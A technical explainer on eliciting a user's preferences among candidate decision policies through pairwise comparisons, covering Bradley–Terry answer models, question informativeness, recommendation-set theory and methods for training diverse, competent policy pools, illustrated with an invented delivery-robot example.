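# Preference elicitation for personalised decision policies: starting from a competent and varied pool of candidates

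## Choosing a decision policy by comparing candidates

A decision policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation. A hospital's rule for allocating scarce beds is a policy, and so is the control program of a self-driving car. Policies that do the same job well may still make different trade-offs, such as between speed and comfort, and people disagree about which they prefer. Preference elicitation means learning what a particular person wants by asking selected questions, here mostly "which of these two do you prefer?". The options come from a candidate pool, a set of policies assembled by the designers, and in many methods the final recommendation does too.

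Most people cannot confidently put exact numbers on their priorities, but they can usually pick one of two options. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, imagine a driver who reports a 3 for scenery, a 2 for traffic and a 1 for road surface. Software could compute that driver's best policy directly, without asking for comparisons. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, also consider pairwise preferences often more natural to give than numerical rewards, and add that they can express some goals that numerical rewards cannot.

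### Policies, rewards and why one policy does not suit everyone

Most research in this area treats the task as a sequential decision problem, in which each action changes the situation that the next action has to deal with. The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of states (descriptions of the world complete enough that the past adds nothing to a prediction of what comes next), actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward, which is a number that arrives after each step. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives the example of a robot reaching for an object on a desk, with a positive reward for getting close to the object and a negative one for hitting an obstacle. A policy π maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Its value is the total reward it collects on average:

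V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

The discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) makes later rewards count for less. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that search for a high-value policy by trial and error.

Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, describe the usual way of choosing a reward, using the example of a water reservoir that generates power, irrigates fields and may flood. An engineer sets a large penalty for floods, a bonus for power and a smaller penalty for dry fields, trains a policy, looks at the result and adjusts the numbers until the behaviour seems acceptable. This process tries only a handful of the possible trade-offs, and it leaves the engineer to make a decision that belongs to the government or to the people who live by the lake. The numbers are also hard to adjust, because doubling the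 reward for power need not double the power generated. Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, warn that small changes in the numbers can produce drastically different behaviour after retraining.

Even a perfectly tuned reward describes only one set of priorities, and people's priorities differ. In a driving simulation that Bıyık reports, users varied widely on how closely the car should keep to the centre of the lane and how far it should stay from the edge of the road. They largely agreed about speed and avoiding collisions, although in another driving experiment in the thesis, one participant preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road.

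Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues (2023), in *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, analysed responses from 193 online workers who had compared rules for giving intensive-care beds to COVID-19 patients. Of these workers, 128 gave a unique sequence of answers to ten questions. This probably overstates the disagreement, because ten questions with three possible answers each allow 59,049 sequences, so a careless click or two can separate people who agree. The policies that participants preferred at the end also varied considerably, although a few were popular.

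### Features, weights and a delivery robot

A principled comparison of policies needs a short description of each one, such as a feature vector, which is a list of numbers that describes the whole policy. Some features are averages over many runs, which the value formula above gives if every step produces a separate reward for each objective. Others describe the policy's form. In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use policies written as decision trees, which are flowcharts of simple tests that end in an action, and include the tree's depth and number of leaves among the features. A step-by-step reward could not capture a limit on the tree's size, because size is a property of the whole tree. They make the strong assumption that the features cover everything about a policy that matters to the user.

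The discussion from here on uses an invented example of a delivery robot that can run on any of five policies. Each policy has an average score from 0 to 10 for speed and another for gentleness, meaning how carefully the robot handles parcels and moves around people.

| Policy | Speed | Gentleness | Utility with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 4.1 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 6.9 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
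| D | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| E | 8.9 | 2.1 | 4.14 |

The last column applies a linear utility, the weighted sum of the features:

u(π) = w₁ × speed + w₂ × gentleness

The preference weights w₁ and w₂ measure how much a user cares about each feature. By convention, they are non-negative and add up to 1. The user in the table has weights of 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for gentleness, so B is worth 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.9. For a user with these weights swapped, A is worth 6.9 and B only 4.1. A user's weights are unknown at the start, so the elicitation method must estimate them well enough to make a good recommendation.

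Linear utility is convenient, but it does not fit every user. For example, it cannot describe a customer who insists on a gentleness of at least 5 and, once that is met, cares only about speed. Some comparisons still hold for every user who likes more of each feature, whatever the shape of their utility. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. C scores higher than D on both features, so it dominates D, and no such user has a reason to choose D. The Pareto frontier is the set of policies that no other available policy dominates, here A, B, C and E.

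*On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the frontier always contains a best policy for any utility that rises with each objective, but that it can become too large to compute. It can also contain policies that add very little. E, for example, is nearly the same as A. It gives up 0.1 of speed for 0.1 of gentleness, which is enough to keep it from being dominated, but it is not the best choice for anyone with a linear utility. E is worth more than A only when the weight on speed is below one half, and C is then worth more than either.

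### The elicitation loop

The procedure starts with a pool of policies and a feature vector for each. Many methods then remove the dominated policies, which for the robot means removing D. The method then repeatedly chooses a pair of policies, asks the user which they prefer, and updates its estimate of the weights. When the budget of questions runs out, it recommends a policy. PASTEL, the method of Milani and colleagues, follows this loop and also generates new candidates between questions.

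Suppose the robot's designers begin with a neutral guess of 0.5 for each weight. On that guess C leads with 6.0, while A, B and E tie at 5.5. Some methods then pick a pair at random for the user to compare, while others calculate which question would be most useful given the answers so far. Here the user sees A and B.

The method now needs a model of how people answer, because people are inconsistent. The most common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring policy i to policy j a logistic function of the difference in utility:

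P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(i) − u(j)]))

The coefficient β sets how reliable the answers are. At β = 0 the user picks at random, and as β grows the user almost always picks the option with the higher utility. Many papers leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. With β = 1, the user in the table picks B over A (a utility difference of 2.8) about 94 per cent of the time, and B over C (a difference of 0.9) about 71 per cent of the time. Doubling all the weights has the same effect as doubling β, so the answers alone don't show whether a user has strong preferences or answers carefully. Shao and colleagues use a model with no randomness, in which the user names the better policy when the gap in utility is large enough to notice and otherwise answers that the two are indistinguishable.

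Say the user chooses B. Milani and colleagues revise the weights with a small step in the direction of the answer:

new w = old w + α(o − p)(f(i) − f(j))

Here o is 1 if the user chose i and 0 if not, p is the probability that the current estimate gave to choosing i, f(i) and f(j) are the feature vectors, and α is the step size. An answer that the estimate already predicted barely moves the weights, and a surprising one moves them further. In the example, i is B and j is A, p is 0.5, and the features differ by −7 on speed and +7 on gentleness. With α = 0.05, the estimate moves from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.325, 0.675). B's estimated value rises to 6.7 and overtakes C's. About 6 times in 100, the same user would have picked A instead, and the same step would have led to a recommendation of A, which is worth only 4.1 to that user. The remedy for such errors is to ask more questions.

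Johnston and colleagues tested a more cautious approach. It keeps every set of weights that fits the answers, with some allowance for inconsistency, rather than a single best guess, and recommends the policy with the highest worst-case utility. If the allowance is zero, the choice of B over A means only that the weight on speed is at most one half. Within that range B could be worth as little as 5.5, while C is worth 6.0 whatever the weights, so the recommendation changes to C even though the pool and the answer are the same as before. Guarding against the worst case leaves this user with a policy worth 0.9 less to them than B.

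### What the user sees

The example so far assumes that the user can judge A and B by looking at them. In practice, a policy is hard to show to people. Its full form is a table of states and actions, and Shao and colleagues ask how anyone could judge a car's safety from a list of states such as "turning left". A small decision tree is much easier to read, but even a reader who can follow every branch will not learn from it how often the robot arrives late.

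A video of one run shows how the robot behaves, such as how it slows down near a child, but not how much its runs differ. Shao and colleagues compare a policy that produces either good or bad runs at random with one that always produces mediocre runs. A single clip of each could make either policy look better. More clips help users see ordinary variation but do little to reveal rare events. If a policy causes one crash in 10,000 deliveries, twenty clips will almost certainly show none, so a user who cares only about safety will see no reason to object to it.

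Their remedy is a small set of weighted runs whose weighted average equals the policy's true average on every objective. For k objectives, k + 1 runs are enough, so the robot would need at most three. In their example, a trip to the airport by car takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and three hours the tenth time, while the subway always takes one hour. The averages are 54 minutes for the drive and 60 for the subway, so a table of averages would favour the drive. A traveller with a flight to catch may well prefer the subway, and the weighted set lets that traveller see why. However, the guarantee covers only the listed objectives, so the set may leave out crashes if nobody listed them.

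The airport trip also shows a limit of the linear model. Hayes and colleagues distinguish users who care about the average over many runs from users who care about each single outcome, such as a patient who will go through a treatment once. With a linear utility, both criteria give a policy the same value. The traveller who accepts six extra minutes on average to avoid a small chance of three hours does not have a linear utility in travel time, so a method that assumes one will infer the wrong preferences from that answer.

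A table of outcomes is quick to read and puts every candidate on the same scale, but it does not show how a policy gets its results. Mone and colleagues built a test case in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it, with treasures to the left and to the right. Policies with similar scores go in opposite directions. If the waters on one side belonged to a foreign state, a navy would care a great deal about the direction but could not tell from the table which way each policy goes.

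Researchers also sometimes leave features out of tables deliberately. Johnston and colleagues described each bed-allocation rule by 16 features but showed participants only 14. They left out two measures of how unevenly survival and access to beds were distributed across age groups because these were harder to interpret, though the algorithm still used them. Participants could in principle work out the unevenness from the figures for each age group, but few probably did in sessions that averaged six and a half minutes.

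### Personal elicitation and pooled training

Comparisons are also standard in training language models. People compare two answers from a model, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, often with the Bradley–Terry formula, then train the language model to score well on it. The mathematics is close to that of the elicitation loop, but this training combines many people's answers into one reward and gives everybody the resulting model, whereas personal elicitation uses one person's answers to choose a policy for that person.

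In the robot example, pooling preferences can leave some customers with a worse policy. Suppose 80 customers in 100 have weights of 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for gentleness, and the other 20 have the reverse. The average weights are 0.38 and 0.62, and B scores highest under them, at 6.34. B is also the policy the 80 would have chosen, and it scores 6.9 under their weights. It scores only 4.1 under the weights of the other 20, who would have got 6.9 from A. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) describes this as a representational failure, in which a single reward reflects the majority's preferences and leaves out the minority's conflicting ones. The same paper mentions intermediate approaches that treat the preferences of different groups of annotators as separate objectives and learn a set of policies instead of one.

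Personal elicitation avoids this conflict only where each person can have their own policy, as when two customers run their robots differently. A hospital needs one rule for allocating its beds. Elicitation can establish what each doctor or patient would choose, but the hospital still has to decide how to reconcile their choices.

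## Why the candidates should be both competent and different

People will answer only a limited number of questions. Johnston and colleagues asked each participant ten, and Bıyık names the small amount of information in each comparison as an important limitation of learning from comparisons. The pool of candidate policies determines what a method can ask about and recommend, so it affects both how much the method learns from a few answers and how well the user fares. Both considerations favour a pool of policies that all do the task well but in different ways.

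### How much one answer reveals

Fisher information is a standard measure of how precisely an observation pins down an unknown number. For the delivery robot, the unknown number is the speed weight w, because the gentleness weight is 1 − w. The difference in utility between policies i and j is

d(w) = w × (difference in speed) + (1 − w) × (difference in gentleness)

The sensitivity s is the rate at which d changes with w. It equals the difference in speed minus the difference in gentleness. Between A and B these differences are 7 and −7, so s = 14.

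Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, the user picks i with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)). Let o be 1 if the user picks i and 0 if not. The log-probability of the answer is o log p + (1 − o) log(1 − p), and its slope with respect to w is (o − p)s. The same factor, o − p, drives the update rule of Milani and colleagues. Fisher information is the average of the squared slope, and the average of (o − p)² is p(1 − p), so

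I(w) = p(1 − p) × s²

Information from separate answers adds up. After many answers, the standard error of the estimated weight is about one divided by the square root of the total. For the user with a speed weight of 0.3, the formula gives these values:

| Pair | Sensitivity s | Chance of picking the first | Information from one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 14 | 0.06 | 10.6 |
| C or B | 7 | 0.29 | 10.1 |
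| A or D | 7 | 0.96 | 2.0 |
| A or E | 0.2 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
| C or D | 0 | 0.99 | 0 |

A and B differ most, but this user nearly always picks B, so most answers carry little information. C and B have half the sensitivity, which cuts s² to a quarter, but the answer is much less predictable, so the information is almost the same. A and D have the same sensitivity as C and B, but D is such a poor policy that the answer is rarely in doubt, and the information falls to a fifth. The choice between A and E is close to a coin toss, so p(1 − p) is near its maximum, but the odds hardly depend on the weight. C beats D by 5 points on both features, so its lead is 5 for every user and the answer carries no information about the weight.

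Estimating the speed weight with a standard error of 0.1 would take about 10 questions comparing A and B, 50 comparing A and D, or 10,000 comparing A and E. The first figure is only rough because, more than half the time, all ten answers would favour B.

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) use the general form of this formula, with a matrix in place of the single number, to decide which pairs of language-model responses people should compare. They conclude that a good pair has very different features and an uncertain outcome. Their analogy is a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) gives similar advice, based on an error bound that has p(1 − p) in the denominator and so becomes very loose when answers are one-sided.

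Simpler rules use only part of the formula. One, described by Shen and colleagues, is to choose the pair whose outcome is hardest to predict. For the robot, with the weights already estimated correctly, that pair is A and E. Another is to choose the pair with the largest predicted gap in utility, here B and D, which yields 0.13. When Shen and colleagues tested eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models, two rules from classical experimental design theory were among the best and most stable. This supports using the formula to choose questions, although the tests used text rather than policies.

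The best pair also depends on the user. At a speed weight of 0.5, A against B yields 49 and C against B only 11.5. At 0.2 the order reverses, with 2.9 for A against B and 6.9 for C against B. A pool of only extreme candidates would therefore lack good questions for users with strong preferences. When there are more than two features, the candidates also have to differ on each of them, since users can't show that they dislike noise if all the robots are equally loud.

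If people never made mistakes, an answer would only show which side of a threshold the weight lies on, such as one half for A and B. Every user would choose C over D and A over D, so we could predict both answers without asking. The 2.0 for A against D comes entirely from mistakes. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who cares only about gentleness picks A over D 73 per cent of the time, while someone who cares only about speed almost always does. Choosing D therefore suggests a low speed weight. This inference is fragile because it depends on mistakes following the model's formula. If people simply clicked the wrong button at a fixed rate, the choice between A and D would give no information about the weight.

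If users answered perfectly, A and E would be a much better pair. They also swap places at a weight of one half, so comparing them would reveal exactly as much as comparing A with B. The argument against near-duplicates therefore depends on the limits of human judgement. In the model of Shao and colleagues, if users noticed only gaps in utility larger than 0.1, nobody could tell A from E.

Shao and colleagues' method estimates how many times more valuable one policy is to the user than another, and solves for the weights from these ratios. The weight estimates are unstable when policies are near-duplicates. E is worth 1.01 times as much as A to the example user, and rounding this to 1 would put the speed weight at 0.5 instead of 0.3. A similar error of 1 per cent in the ratio of A to B would move the estimate by less than 0.01. Shao and colleagues therefore look for policies whose values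 point in clearly different directions. They also compare the other policies with a benchmark policy that the user values highly, because the ratios are hard to estimate if the benchmark is worth little.

### What questions cannot repair

However well a method learns the weights, it can recommend only what it has. The user's total loss is the utility of the best achievable policy minus the utility of the recommended one, and it splits into two parts:

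loss = [u(best achievable) − u(best in pool)] + [u(best in pool) − u(recommended)]

The first part, the approximation error, comes from policies missing from the pool, and the second, the selection error, comes from choosing the wrong policy in the pool. Asking more questions can reduce the selection error but not the approximation error.

Suppose the designers could build only the five robot policies. If B is missing from the pool, the best policy for the user with a speed weight of 0.3 is C, which is worth 6.0 instead of 6.9. That user loses 0.9 even if the method asks enough questions to learn the user's weights exactly. If B is in the pool, the method can ask the user one question, whether they prefer A or B, and recommend whichever they pick. The user picks wrongly only about 6 per cent of the time and loses 2.8 when that happens, so the average loss is 0.16, compared with 0.9 without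 B.

The approximation error differs from user to user. Someone who cares only about speed loses nothing when B is missing, while someone who cares only about gentleness loses 3 points. If speed weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average loss is 0.64. If C were missing instead, the average loss would be 0.04, because C is the best choice only for weights between 3/7 and 4/7. Removing D or E would cause no loss.

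These figures assume a linear utility, which may understate C's importance. A customer who insists on a gentleness of at least 5, and beyond that cares only about speed, wants C, which has a speed of 6. Without C, the customer must take B, which has a speed of 2. Designers who do not know the shape of people's utilities therefore have a reason to keep balanced policies that a linear calculation would discard.

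*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) distinguishes the items that a method can ask about from those it can recommend. The approximation error depends only on the items it can recommend. A policy can be useful in a question even if no one would want to run it, which raises the question of whether designers should build separate candidates for asking and recommending.

### Good recommendations are also good questions

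Without information about the user, the method might treat every speed weight from 0 to 1 as equally likely. C is then the best single recommendation, worth 6.0 on average, just as it was under the neutral guess of equal weights. If the user instead sees two policies and keeps the one they prefer, the value of the pair is the utility of the better policy at each weight, averaged over all possible weights. This value is 7.25 for A and B, 6.64 for A and C, 6.00 for C and D, and 5.53 for A and E.

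C is therefore the best single policy, but the best pair is A and B, which suit different people and together serve most users well. Adding D to C helps nobody. A and E suit the same people, so offering both is barely better than offering one.

Viappiani and Boutilier (2010), in *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, connected this calculation to the choice of questions. They measured a question's value by the expected utility of the best recommendation the method could make after the user answers. If answers are perfectly reliable, the best set of k options to recommend is also the best set of k options to ask about, and it has the same value for both purposes, so the method doesn't need to show users poor options to learn more.

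The proof has three steps:

1. Any set is worth at least as much as a question as it is as an offer, because after the answer the method can always recommend the option that the user picked, and sometimes it can do better.
2. Take any question and replace each option with the best recommendation the method could make if the user picked it. As an offer, the new set is worth at least as much as the old question, because users who choose from it directly get the best option for their own weights, whereas the method would have had to choose for them.
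3. Suppose some question were worth more than the best offer. The replacement in step 2 would then produce an even better offer, which is a contradiction.

The robot example illustrates the second step. If the method asks users to choose between A and C, those who pick C have a speed weight below 4/7, and the best recommendation for this group is B. The best recommendation for those who pick A is A. The question is worth 7.21. Replacing C with B gives the set A and B, which is worth 7.25 as an offer.

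The table compares the two roles. Its last column uses Bradley–Terry answers with β = 1.

| Pair | Value as an offer, perfect choice | Value as a question, perfect answer | Value as a question, unreliable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7.25 | 7.25 | 7.13 |
| A and C | 6.64 | 7.21 | 6.83 |
| C and D | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| A and E | 5.53 | 7.25 | 6.00 |
| A and D | 5.50 | 6.00 | 6.09 |

The theorem does not work in reverse, since a pair of options can be a poor offer but an excellent question. A and E are worth only 5.53 as an offer, but they are as good a question as A and B if the answer is perfectly reliable. If answers are unreliable, asking about A and E has no value, because no answer would change the recommendation from C. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, give another example of a poor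 offer that is a good question, with five options and one unknown weight. The pair with the lowest value as an offer, 0.507, is worth 0.673 as a question, almost as much as the best pair (0.674).

How closely the theorem holds when users make mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. If users pick each inferior option with the same small probability, it still holds for sets of up to k options. If their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, it holds only approximately. For pairs, the best offer is then worth at most 0.279/β less than the best question, or 0.28 points for the robot. The gap is small because users rarely choose wrongly when the options differ greatly in utility, and they lose little by choosing wrongly when the difference is small. The expected loss is largest when the utilities differ by about 1.28/β, where users choose wrongly about 22 per cent of the time.

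Even when answers are very unreliable, the best pair of options to offer can differ from the best pair to ask about. This happens in the five-option example with utilities between 0 and 1 and β = 1, where the best question compares the two most extreme options.

The same paper also proves a version of this result for methods that minimise worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the recommended option and the best one for the user. After the user chooses B over A, such a method would recommend B. B can be at most 0.5 points worse than the best policy, whereas C could be 3 points worse. Given the same answer, the worst-case rule that Johnston and colleagues tested picks C.

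The theorem links a pool's variety to users' likely preferences. A and D differ by 8 points on speed, more than A and B do, but they make a poor pair because D is not the best choice for anyone. Viappiani and Boutilier call an option setwise dominated if, for every plausible weighting, at least one other option in the set is better. E is setwise dominated in a set with A and C, even though it lies on the Pareto frontier. Adding such an option to an offer makes no difference to a perfectly reliable user, but it can harm others, who may pick it by mistake.

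The theorem also resolves the question about separate candidates, at least for reliable users, because Viappiani and Boutilier show that a question about hypothetical options is never worth more than the best question about real ones. However, the result covers only the next question, so the best pair now may not be the best start to a series of ten. It also concerns choices between whole policies. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) notes that the equivalence holds for questions about items without attributes, so the theorem does not settle the value of asking users whether they would like a gentler robot.

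### Close calls and overlooked differences

If every candidate is competent, many comparisons will be close, and people answer close comparisons unreliably. But recommending the worse of two options loses little when they are close in value. In an example from Viappiani and Boutilier with β = 3, a user choosing between options worth 1 and 0.99 picks the worse one almost half the time, but the expected loss is only 0.005. For options worth 0.66 and 0.33, the user picks the worse one 27 per cent of the time, and the expected loss is 0.089.

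For learning the weights, the remedy is to compare policies that differ more. In general, the information in an answer is β²p(1 − p)s². If the example user answered half as reliably (β = 0.5), the information from comparing C with B would fall from 10.1 to 2.9, while the information from comparing A with B, which differ more, would fall only from 10.6 to 7.8. If the user answered twice as reliably (β = 2), comparing C with B would give far more information than comparing A with B, 23.9 against 2.9. A pool for both kinds of user therefore needs extreme policies and some in between.

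Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, identifies a harder problem. A user's answers may be split evenly between two options because the options are about equally good, or because an important difference between them is hard to notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a sign that the options have similar value. Suppose B's extra care around people is barely visible in the clips, and the user picks B and C equally often. The method would infer a speed weight of 3/7, at which B and C are worth the same, although this user would gain 0.9 from having B. Repeating the question would only make the method more confident in the wrong weight.

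Xing also reports that people differ widely in how sharply they respond to a difference. In a dataset of perceptual comparisons, this sensitivity varied sixfold between evaluators. Response times carried information about the size of the difference that was missing from the choices alone, so recording them might help to separate indifference from difficulty. A second dataset, of people's votes between language models on Chatbot Arena, contained more circular preferences than chance would explain, so no single set of scores can represent those votes. Uneven attention could produce such cycles, but so could disagreement between voters, which makes the cycles weaker evidence about how one person answers a series of questions.

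Users may overlook what matters even when the candidates are varied. Xing argues that choosing questions more cleverly cannot make up for a lack of attention unless the questions also improve attention. Designers would also need to present the candidates so that the relevant differences are visible.

### The cost of a larger pool

A larger pool allows more questions and cannot increase the approximation error, but it takes longer to search. In *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011), an exact search for the best question took 1,815 seconds with 187 options and two weeks with 506. Searching for the best offer instead, which the theorem allows, took 405 seconds and two days, respectively.

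Approximate methods avoid most of this computation. One repeats the replacement step from the proof until the set stops improving. It took less than 0.2 seconds on both datasets, but it may not find the best set. Another starts with the best single option and adds whichever option helps most. With reliable answers, it always finds a pair worth at least 75 per cent as much as the best pair. For the robot, it starts with C, adds A or B, and reaches 6.64, or 92 per cent of the best value. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) uses this greedy approach to choose which sets of interventions to show a user.

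*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (2020) describes an earlier procedure that can handle up to hundreds of thousands of listed alternatives. But a task with 100 states and three actions in each has 3¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, far too many to list, so someone has to decide which ones to build. Each candidate needs training and enough test runs to measure its features. If the designers can train and test only a few policies, every near-duplicate such as E takes the place of one that might have suited a different user.

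Enlarging the pool to serve people with different priorities can also increase the selection error. A is there for people who value speed, but including it creates a small chance that the example user will end up with a policy worth 4.1. If the pool contained only B and C, that user would get a policy worth at least 6.0.

### A wrong list of features

All these calculations assume that the features include everything the user cares about. Suppose B is noisy, noise is not one of the features, and the example user dislikes it enough to take 1.5 points off B's utility. B is then worth 5.4 to this user, less than C's 6.0.

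A method that estimates both the speed weight and β can still fit this user's choices between A, B and C perfectly. It would estimate a speed weight of 0.46 and a β of 2.5, which describe a careful person who values speed and gentleness almost equally. The user actually values gentleness far more than speed and dislikes noise. More questions about these three policies would not reveal the mistake, because the wrong model predicts the answers exactly as well as the right one.

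The harm appears when the designers could offer a quiet version of B with the same speed and gentleness. It would be worth 6.9 to the user, but only 5.8 under the fitted weights, so the method would still recommend C. The designers might not even build it, because it matches B on every listed feature. The user would lose 0.9, but the designers' calculation would show no approximation error.

The other two arguments fail for the same reason. The formula for information would measure how precisely the answers determine a weight that does not describe the user, and the expected value of each pair would be calculated from the wrong utilities. In a related result, Xing proves that if an outside influence, such as a liking for familiar formats, adds a fixed amount to each option's appeal, the Bradley–Terry model can absorb it into the scores without fitting the data any worse. A good fit therefore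 does not show that the scores reflect what people would prefer on reflection.

Designers who suspect that their list is incomplete therefore have a reason to keep policies that behave differently even when they score the same. Mone and colleagues' policies, which sent submarines in opposite directions, are an example.

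## Generating different policies that all do the task well

When a task has one known reward, the simplest way to get several policies is to repeat the training with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. The policies start out different but often end up doing the task in much the same way. Between 2015 and 2023, researchers developed several methods that reward different behaviour directly or store different solutions separately.

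### Why retraining often produces near-copies

Reinforcement learning repeats whatever earns reward, so it tends to find the easiest solution, whatever the seed. Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019) studied this in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, using simple navigation tasks. In one, an obstacle blocks the direct path to the goal, and the two ways round it are equally good. Repeated runs of ordinary training found only one of them, and many runs never reached the goal. On two other tasks with several goals, ten restarts found the full range of solutions, but Masood and Doshi-Velez's method needed only four policies or fewer.

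*Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in a simulated dog rewarded for standing. Every independently trained policy stood on four legs, although the dog can also earn a high reward on three.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*, needed varied policies for simulated robot hands so that people could compare them. They state that policies trained from different seeds are likely to collapse into one or a few kinds of behaviour, and they add a diversity loss, a penalty for resembling the policies already in the set:

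loss = average over earlier policies i of E[ −1 / (1 + log πᵢ(a|s)) ]

Here, a is an action that the new policy takes in state s, and πᵢ(a|s) is the probability that earlier policy i would take it. If that probability is 0.2, the penalty is 1.64, and if it is 0.001, the penalty is 0.17. The new policy can therefore reduce its loss by choosing actions that the earlier policies would rarely take. However, the formula divides by zero at a probability of about 0.37 and turns negative above that, which favours copying the earlier policies. This flaw may matter little for policies that control robot hands, because they set 20 or more continuous values at each step, so any exact action usually has a very low probability density.

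Ding and colleagues tested the loss on three tasks, with ten policies per method. They measured variety as the average distance between the policies' trajectories, the sequences of states the policies pass through.

| Task | Distance, seeds only | Distance, diversity loss | Success, seeds only | Success, diversity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over an object | 53.0 | 58.7 | 85.4% | 85.2% |
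| Handling a pen | 77.9 | 78.4 | 74.8% | 89.3% |
| Catching | 53.8 | 57.3 | 76.2% | 81.3% |

The loss raised the distance by 11 per cent on the first task, 0.6 per cent on the second and 6.5 per cent on the third. These modest gains are weak evidence of a collapse. The seeds alone may have produced varied policies, or most of the distance may be ordinary variation between runs. Ding and colleagues do not report the distance between two runs of the same policy, which would help to settle this. The apparent improvement on the pen task is also uncertain, because success rates varied widely between policies, with standard deviations of 23 to 39 percentage points.

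In the next stage, five human labellers compared pairs of video clips and chose the more human-like movement. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to adjust the policies. After four rounds, the labellers preferred the adjusted policies in 35.7 per cent of trials and the originals in 13.4 per cent, and were unsure in the other 50.9 per cent. The average success rate on the 17 training tasks fell from 55 to 47 per cent. The adjusted policies were trained on a weighted sum of the task reward and the learned reward, so a gain in one could offset a loss in the other.

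### Requiring a share of the best reward

A more direct approach is to set a minimum for the task reward and make the policies as different as possible above it:

maximise Diversity(π₁, …, πₙ) subject to V(πᵢ) ≥ αV* for every i

V* is the highest reward any policy can achieve. The competence threshold α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0.9, every policy in the pool must earn at least 90 per cent of V*.

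Suppose the delivery robot's task reward is the average of speed and gentleness. C has the highest reward, 6.0, so a threshold of 0.9 requires a reward of at least 5.4. A, B and E each score 5.5 and pass, while D scores 1.0 and fails. The threshold removes D, the incompetent policy, but keeps E, the near-duplicate, so the diversity term has to exclude E.

Setting the threshold as a share of the best reward makes sense only if the reward has a sensible zero. Adding 100 points to every policy's reward would leave their order unchanged, but D would then pass, with 101 points against a required 95.4. If the best possible reward is −10, a threshold of 0.9 requires −9, which no policy can reach. Designers whose rewards are mainly penalties would do better to state how many points below the best reward they will accept.

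### Measuring how differently two policies behave

The diversity term needs a measure of distance between policies. The diversity loss for robot hands compares actions one state at a time, but two policies can take different actions and still behave much the same overall. The other methods compare the states the policies visit and the actions they take there.

The occupancy measure d(s, a) is the share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. The policy's average reward is the sum of these shares, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. A complete occupancy measure has an entry for every state and action, which is impractical for a walking robot with continuous joint angles. The usual shortcut is to describe each moment by a few features φ(s, a), such as joint positions and speeds, and average them over the policy's behaviour. This average, ψ, is called the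 expected features or successor features.

Suppose the delivery robot can cross a building through a corridor or a courtyard, and both routes take the same time. One policy uses the corridor on 80 per cent of trips and another on 60 per cent. If the features are the shares of time spent in each place, ψ is (0.8, 0.2) for the first policy and (0.6, 0.4) for the second. The squared distance between them is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The squared distance between a policy that always uses the corridor and one that always uses the courtyard is 2.

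*Multiple Plans are Better than One* (Ghasemi, Crafts and colleagues, 2020) compares complete occupancy measures using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This averages the two distributions and measures how far each lies from that average, on a scale from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. For the routes above, the divergence is 0.03 between the 80 per cent and 60 per cent policies and 1 between the two policies that never share a route.

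Masood and Doshi-Velez compare whole runs using the maximum mean discrepancy. It requires a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two runs are. If x and x′ are independent runs of one policy, and y and y′ are independent runs of the other, then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

The discrepancy is large when runs of the same policy resemble each other more than they resemble runs of the other policy. In this example, k is 1 when two runs take the same route and 0 otherwise. Two runs of the 80 per cent policy match with probability 0.68, two runs of the 60 per cent policy with probability 0.52, and one run of each with probability 0.56. The result is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08, which equals the squared distance between the expected features.

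The measures can also give different results. For example, one robot might spend the first half of every trip in the corridor and the second half in the courtyard, while another tosses a coin to choose one route and stays on it. Both spend half their time in each place on average, so a distance based only on those two shares is zero, although a customer who wants a predictable route would see a clear difference. A kernel that compares whole runs can detect this difference. The complete occupancy measure can too, because only the second robot ever visits the far end of the corridor.

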